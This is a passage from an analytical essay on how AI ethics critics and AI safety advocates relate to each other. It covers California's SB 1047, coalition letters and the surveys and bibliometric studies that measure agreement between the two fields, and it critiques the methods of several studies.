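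### California's SB 1047 and federal pre-emption

Legislative campaigns are better evidence of alliances than statements are, because organisations spend money and political favours on them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, from the AI safety side; Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic inequality; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill.

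OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported the final version. OpenAI's opposition is awkward for both sides of the debate over whether talk of extinction is marketing. Critics can say that Altman gave up nothing by signing the extinction statement and then resisted a bill that would have burdened his company. But if companies talked about extinction to obtain convenient laws, they should have welcomed a law about catastrophic risk, and three of the largest opposed it.

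Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. He argued that it might burden California's AI companies, and that it focused on the largest models and ignored smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, a point many fairness researchers would accept. Concern about AI in ordinary use therefore helped to justify vetoing a bill about catastrophic risk. A year later Newsom signed a narrower safety law.

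Both sides then had to defend state AI laws against federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation. Pre-emption could remove both California's safety law and its deepfake laws, so an advocate who cares about only one still has a reason to help defend the other.

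The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) contains a joint letter asking Congress to make federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling". Forty organisations signed it, including the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Data & Society. The original signatories also included Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that campaign on risks from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress, so the others had not agreed in advance to sign beside it. The table compares this letter with the declaration.

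| Organisation | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Economic Policy Institute letter |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Through its Tech Institute | Yes |
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Yes |
| SAG-AFTRA | Yes | No |
| Communications Workers of America | No | Yes |
| Leadership Conference | No | Yes |
| Data & Society | No | Yes |
| ACLU, AI Now Institute, DAIR | No | No |
| Encode | Yes | Yes |
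| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes, added later |
| ControlAI, PauseAI | Yes | No |

The signatories opened the letter with discrimination, privacy and workers' economic security, and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Two of the organisations that signed it but not the declaration, the Leadership Conference and Data & Society, work on civil rights and the social effects of technology. They were willing to sign alongside groups concerned with advanced AI when the text was about workers and discrimination. We can't infer from their signatures how likely they think a catastrophe is.

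The letter also gives a simpler account of how companies influence law-making. Its signatories say the AI industry, investors and lobbyists spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 pressing Congress to block state laws. If that is right, the main obstacle to rules on present harms is ordinary lobbying against regulation, and AI safety organisations are on the same side as the critics.

### Reasons for refusing

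The ACLU signed neither text, perhaps because nobody asked it to or because it prefers lawsuits and its own bills. Some critics, however, have given reasons that would lead them to refuse to sign.

Gebru and Bender regard superintelligence as a fantasy, and they think a campaign to ban it advertises AI companies by giving the public the impression that the companies might build it. They also distrust the movement's founders and funders. A union could answer that it needs votes in Congress more than agreement about philosophy. But a scholar loses more by endorsing a claim she thinks is false, because her influence depends on readers trusting her judgement, while a union whose contract covers AI can point to that contract as a result of its alliances.

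Khlaif and Myers West object to AI safety organisations' engineering standards. Someone who shares that objection can support a strict law on military AI and still refuse to let those organisations write the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would object on policy grounds, because they oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies, and a prohibition on superintelligence might require such restrictions. They could consistently join AI safety groups in campaigning for whistleblower protection while opposing them on licensing.

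Critics who refuse to join a coalition also have less influence over how it defines safety, which may be why the declaration doesn't mention discrimination. Hardin's account of its drafting doesn't list who attended the workshops. Civil-rights organisations may have stayed away because the text left out discrimination, or the drafters may have left it out because those organisations weren't there.

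## What surveys and studies of published papers show

The critics quoted so far are mostly well known, and signatures show only what organisations will endorse in public. To learn about less prominent people, some researchers have analysed thousands of papers on AI ethics and AI safety, while others have surveyed AI researchers in general.

### How often each field discusses the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. For AI ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society since 2018. For AI safety, they extended an earlier collection with work, including preprints, from 35 organisations and some individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. The organisations range from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, to Meta, so many of the safety papers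 deal with ordinary engineering problems such as noisy data.

They had an OpenAI language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly the writers discuss the other field's positions) and integration (how far they combine the two fields' concerns). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, so each paper falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it scored high or low on each scale. The table covers the 3,536 papers with full text available online.

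| Category | Engagement | Integration | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% (24) | 2.7% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% (21) | 2.1% (38) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% (26) | 0.3% (6) |

Overall, 95.4 percent of the papers count as disengaged. Three quarters of the AI ethics papers never mention AI safety, and another 21 percent mention it but are still classed as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, but low scores can't show whether the disengagement was deliberate.

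AI ethics researchers rejected AI safety's framing outright in only 26 papers, or 1.48 percent. That is more than four times the rate at which AI safety researchers rejected the framing of AI ethics, which was 0.34 percent. In another 45 AI ethics papers, the researchers combined the two fields' concerns, so rejection is a minority position even among the few who do more than mention AI safety.

The 26 may also include fairly mild criticism. One of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of outright rejection is the functionality paper by Raji and her colleagues, which called fears of uncontrollable AI premature but legitimate.

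Part of the disagreement is about methods for teaching AI systems what people want, which the list of eight beliefs doesn't cover. These methods come up in 37.5 percent of the confrontational papers from both fields, compared with 10.1 percent of the disengaged ones. The confrontational writers question, for example, whether developers can combine people's conflicting values into a single target for a machine. A critic could raise this objection while accepting that AI is very capable and that losing control of it is a serious risk.

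### How far to trust the coding

Language models can misread papers, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They scored the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare categories and 100 chosen at random from the rest.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches. If two readers agree on a share *a* of the papers and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, if each reader calls 90 percent of papers "disengaged", they would agree on 82 percent even if they assigned the labels at random, so actual agreement of 91 percent gives a kappa of only 0.5.

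The first kappa values were modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when they found the reasons justified, which raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62. People are more likely to accept an answer just after seeing a plausible argument for it, so the first values are a better guide to how often independent readers would agree.

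The random check also covered only 100 papers. Even if the model had made no mistakes in those, up to about 3 percent of the other papers classed as disengaged could belong in another category (at the 95 percent confidence level). That would be about 100 missed papers, compared with the 163 that the researchers found. Disengagement would still account for more than 92 percent of the total, but the figure of 26 confrontational papers is uncertain.

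Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record the views that the 163 papers expressed on particular risks and remedies. It sorted the risks and remedies into 94 codes, such as safety testing, and classed each view as endorsing, qualifying, contesting or merely describing the risk or remedy. Of the 1,254 views, 70.9 percent were endorsements, 26.3 percent were qualified, and only 17 (1.36 percent) contested a risk or remedy.

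This suggests much more agreement than there probably is. The researchers call 32 of the 163 papers radically confrontational, so at least 15 of those contain no contested stance. One likely reason is that the model could record an attack as an endorsement. One of its codes is "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives", and a writer who attacks the idea of superintelligence would presumably count as endorsing that. The researchers did not check this part of the coding against independent judgement.

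Another result depends less on how the model classified disagreement. A theme about anticipating catastrophe and disputing how people frame it appears in 44 percent of the bridging papers, which seek to work with the other field, and in 44 percent of the confrontational papers, which reject it.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied collaboration instead of content. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and the largest machine-learning conferences, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

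The keywords also determined how each paper was classified. A paper that matches *s* safety keywords and *e* ethics keywords scores *s* / (*s* + *e*), where 1 means safety, 0 means ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Each author gets a score in the same way from all their papers. Roytburg and Miller analysed only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, but that 51 percent of authors were mixed.

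Half the authors are mixed, belonging to neither side, but Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out of the collaboration figures or assigned each of them to a side. Otherwise, it seems impossible for five in six collaborations to stay within one side. Of the collaborations that involve a safety author, 73.5 percent are with another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2 percent. Out of every 100 collaborations, the only numbers that fit all three figures are about 47 between safety authors, 36 between ethics authors and 17 between the two sides. These add up to 100, which leaves none for mixed authors.

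If the study left out authors who publish on both ethics and safety, the 83.1 percent describes only the half who stick to one subject, and it is no surprise that they mostly work with one another. If it assigned each of them to one field, someone with six ethics papers and five safety papers would count as purely an ethics author. Both figures can be correct either way, but 83.1 percent is a poor summary of how separate the fields are.

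Authors can also easily be labelled "mixed". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* lists "validation" and "explainability" as safety keywords in its appendix, but "transparency" and "copyright" as ethics keywords. An ethics researcher who mentions validating her data may therefore count as partly a safety researcher. Overall, 9.5 percent of papers are mixed. If each of an author's papers independently had a 9.5 percent chance of being mixed, 39 percent of authors with five papers would be labelled mixed without ever changing subject.

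Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The keywords found 90.7 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41.3 and 56 percent respectively. They used the language model to filter out these false matches, and people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with more than 90 percent of them. But Roytburg and Miller used the model only to choose which papers to keep, and still used the unreliable keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed.

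Roytburg and Miller also measured how often a chain of co-authors connects a researcher in one field to a researcher in the other. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of these pairs, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the field labels were random. The separation is therefore real but not very large.

The same count shows that AI ethics researchers are not a close-knit group. Within five steps, 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers were connected, but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a random safety researcher than to a random ethics researcher. This is probably because ethics papers tend to have fewer authors.

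Co-authorship is weak evidence of what a researcher believes. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, for example, is concerned about existential risk, but a reader could easily miss that by inferring her opinions from her co-authors on the 2025 paper against AGI as a goal.

### What AI researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Most respondents worked in universities, 81 percent were men, and the survey was only in English.

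One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers assigned each of the 3,718 answers up to three topics by hand. The table shows some of the results.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
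| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's interest in speculative, long-term dangers. The figure is good evidence that most AI researchers did not put extinction first among their worries in 2024. But it doesn't show that they thought the risk negligible, because they were asked to name only one worry.

Reading the answers that way would also dismiss the critics' own concerns. Only 4.5 percent named bias, the subject of much of the research at FAccT, but that does not mean the other 95.5 percent think biased algorithms are harmless. Answers about existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears total at most 12 percent, which is more than any single worry in the survey.

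People give very different answers when a survey asks about probability. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent gave a chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated respondents as if they had special insight into the future, and that the organisation behind it concentrates on existential risk. These are fair criticisms, and a number given on request may not be a considered belief. But the two results don't contradict each other, because a respondent, like the advocate who would regulate hiring algorithms first, can put the odds of catastrophe at one in ten and still worry most about something else.

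The 2024 survey also shows that AI researchers in general share some of the beliefs that outsiders attribute to the critics. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, which is close to belief 8. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They might have answered differently after the events of 2026, but doubt about the industry's main strategy was then common among AI researchers.

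Some answers did fit the stereotypes. About half of respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and they were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent against 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent against 10 percent). But they were also more likely to name privacy, which outsiders usually associate with AI ethics.

### Overstated, but still a concern

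Field asked 111 machine-learning experts, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think humans could always turn them off and catastrophic risks were overstated. The others tended to think advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

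These are clusters of opinions, and most people don't belong neatly to one or the other. Field linked two statements if the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, so many people must have given answers from both clusters.

In Field's survey, 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 percent therefore agreed with both statements. A critic who calls the danger exaggerated may still think researchers should be concerned about it, so her remark alone is not enough to attribute belief 5 to her.

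Field also found that people who had not heard of key ideas from the AI safety literature were less worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will seek resources and try to survive, correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks are overstated. People who are already worried are also more likely to read the literature. About one in ten of those invited responded, and most of the few safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

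A larger study by Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their patterns of answers about risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8 percent were ambiguous, 20.6 percent were positive and 9.5 percent were sceptical. The largest group doesn't fit a division between people who believe in AI's power and people who dismiss it.

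### A survey of the critics themselves

These studies contradict the idea that AI ethics researchers argue in print for a common set of beliefs about AI safety, since most of the researchers don't mention the subject. The studies can't rule out that the researchers agree in private. If every author at FAccT thought loss of control was impossible but saw no reason to say so in a paper about loan decisions, the counts would be much the same. The surveys did ask for opinions, but they covered AI researchers in general, and the published results don't separate out the critics.

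Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that scholars have begun to map the AI safety community, but that equivalent research on AI ethics is "largely lacking". Studying conference papers also misses most union officials, civil-rights lawyers and data workers, as well as the books, open letters and social media posts that created the stereotype. Gebru and Torres published their paper on TESCREAL in First Monday, so it isn't among the 1,775 AI ethics papers.

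A survey to fill this gap would need to sample people by their work, not their opinions. It could find fairness researchers through lists of FAccT authors, critical theorists and STS scholars through journals and scholarly societies, negotiators and organisers through unions and data workers' associations, and lawyers and policy staff through the main civil-rights organisations. It should not recruit the fifth group separately, because its members share a belief rather than an occupation. Researchers would learn that group's size from the answers. Respondents who don't object to AI safety, and a sample of safety researchers, would provide a comparison.

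The questions would have to separate claims that critics and outsiders often run together:

- **Priorities (1):** How would you divide $100 between reducing present harms and preventing future catastrophes?
- **Causes (2):** Would a more accurate system have prevented this particular harm?
- **Capability (3):** Which of these ten tasks can current AI systems do reliably?
- **AGI (4):** Is it possible, and does the term have a clear meaning? (two questions)
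- **Loss of control (5):** How likely is it within 20 years?
- **Distraction (6):** Does talk of extinction reduce public attention to present harms, money for work on them, or legislators' time? Does it help companies? (four questions)
- **Ideology (7):** What share of AI safety researchers do you think are longtermists?
- **Responsibility (8):** Who should pay when a customer misuses a model?

Every question would offer "I have no view" as an answer, so that a union negotiator who has never thought about AGI does not have to invent an opinion. Lawyers and union staff should also be able to give their own opinion separately from their organisation's position. Asking respondents what they think most of their colleagues believe would also help. If 20 percent of fairness researchers thought the risk of losing control of AI was negligible, but guessed that 70 percent of their colleagues did,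 the stereotype would be common inside the field as well as outside it.

Researchers need about 160 answers from each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 percent agreement in one and 45 percent in another. O'Donovan's team and Bao's both had response rates of about 8 percent. At that rate, researchers would have to invite 2,000 people per group, and there may not be that many civil-rights lawyers who work on AI. For the smaller groups, they would need to approach people personally and persuade a much larger share to answer.

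Low response rates would also distort the results if people with strong views were more likely to reply. Suppose 30 percent of critics think the risk of losing control of AI is negligible, and 12 percent of them answer the survey, compared with 6 percent of the other critics. The survey result would then be 46 percent instead of 30. Critics who distrust effective altruist money might also ignore a survey it funded. A survey would have a better chance of reaching both sides if a critic and a safety researcher wrote the questions together and published them in advance.

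Researchers could then measure uniformity by counting how many respondents hold all eight beliefs. The result could be low even if every belief were popular. If 80 percent held each belief and the beliefs were independent, only 17 percent would hold all eight. For half to hold all eight, about 92 percent would have to hold each one. Real beliefs tend to go together, so the actual share would probably be higher than independence implies, and the size of the difference would show how strongly the critics' beliefs are linked.

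Repeating the survey every year would show whether critics who doubt AI because it performs badly do change their answers as the systems improve.
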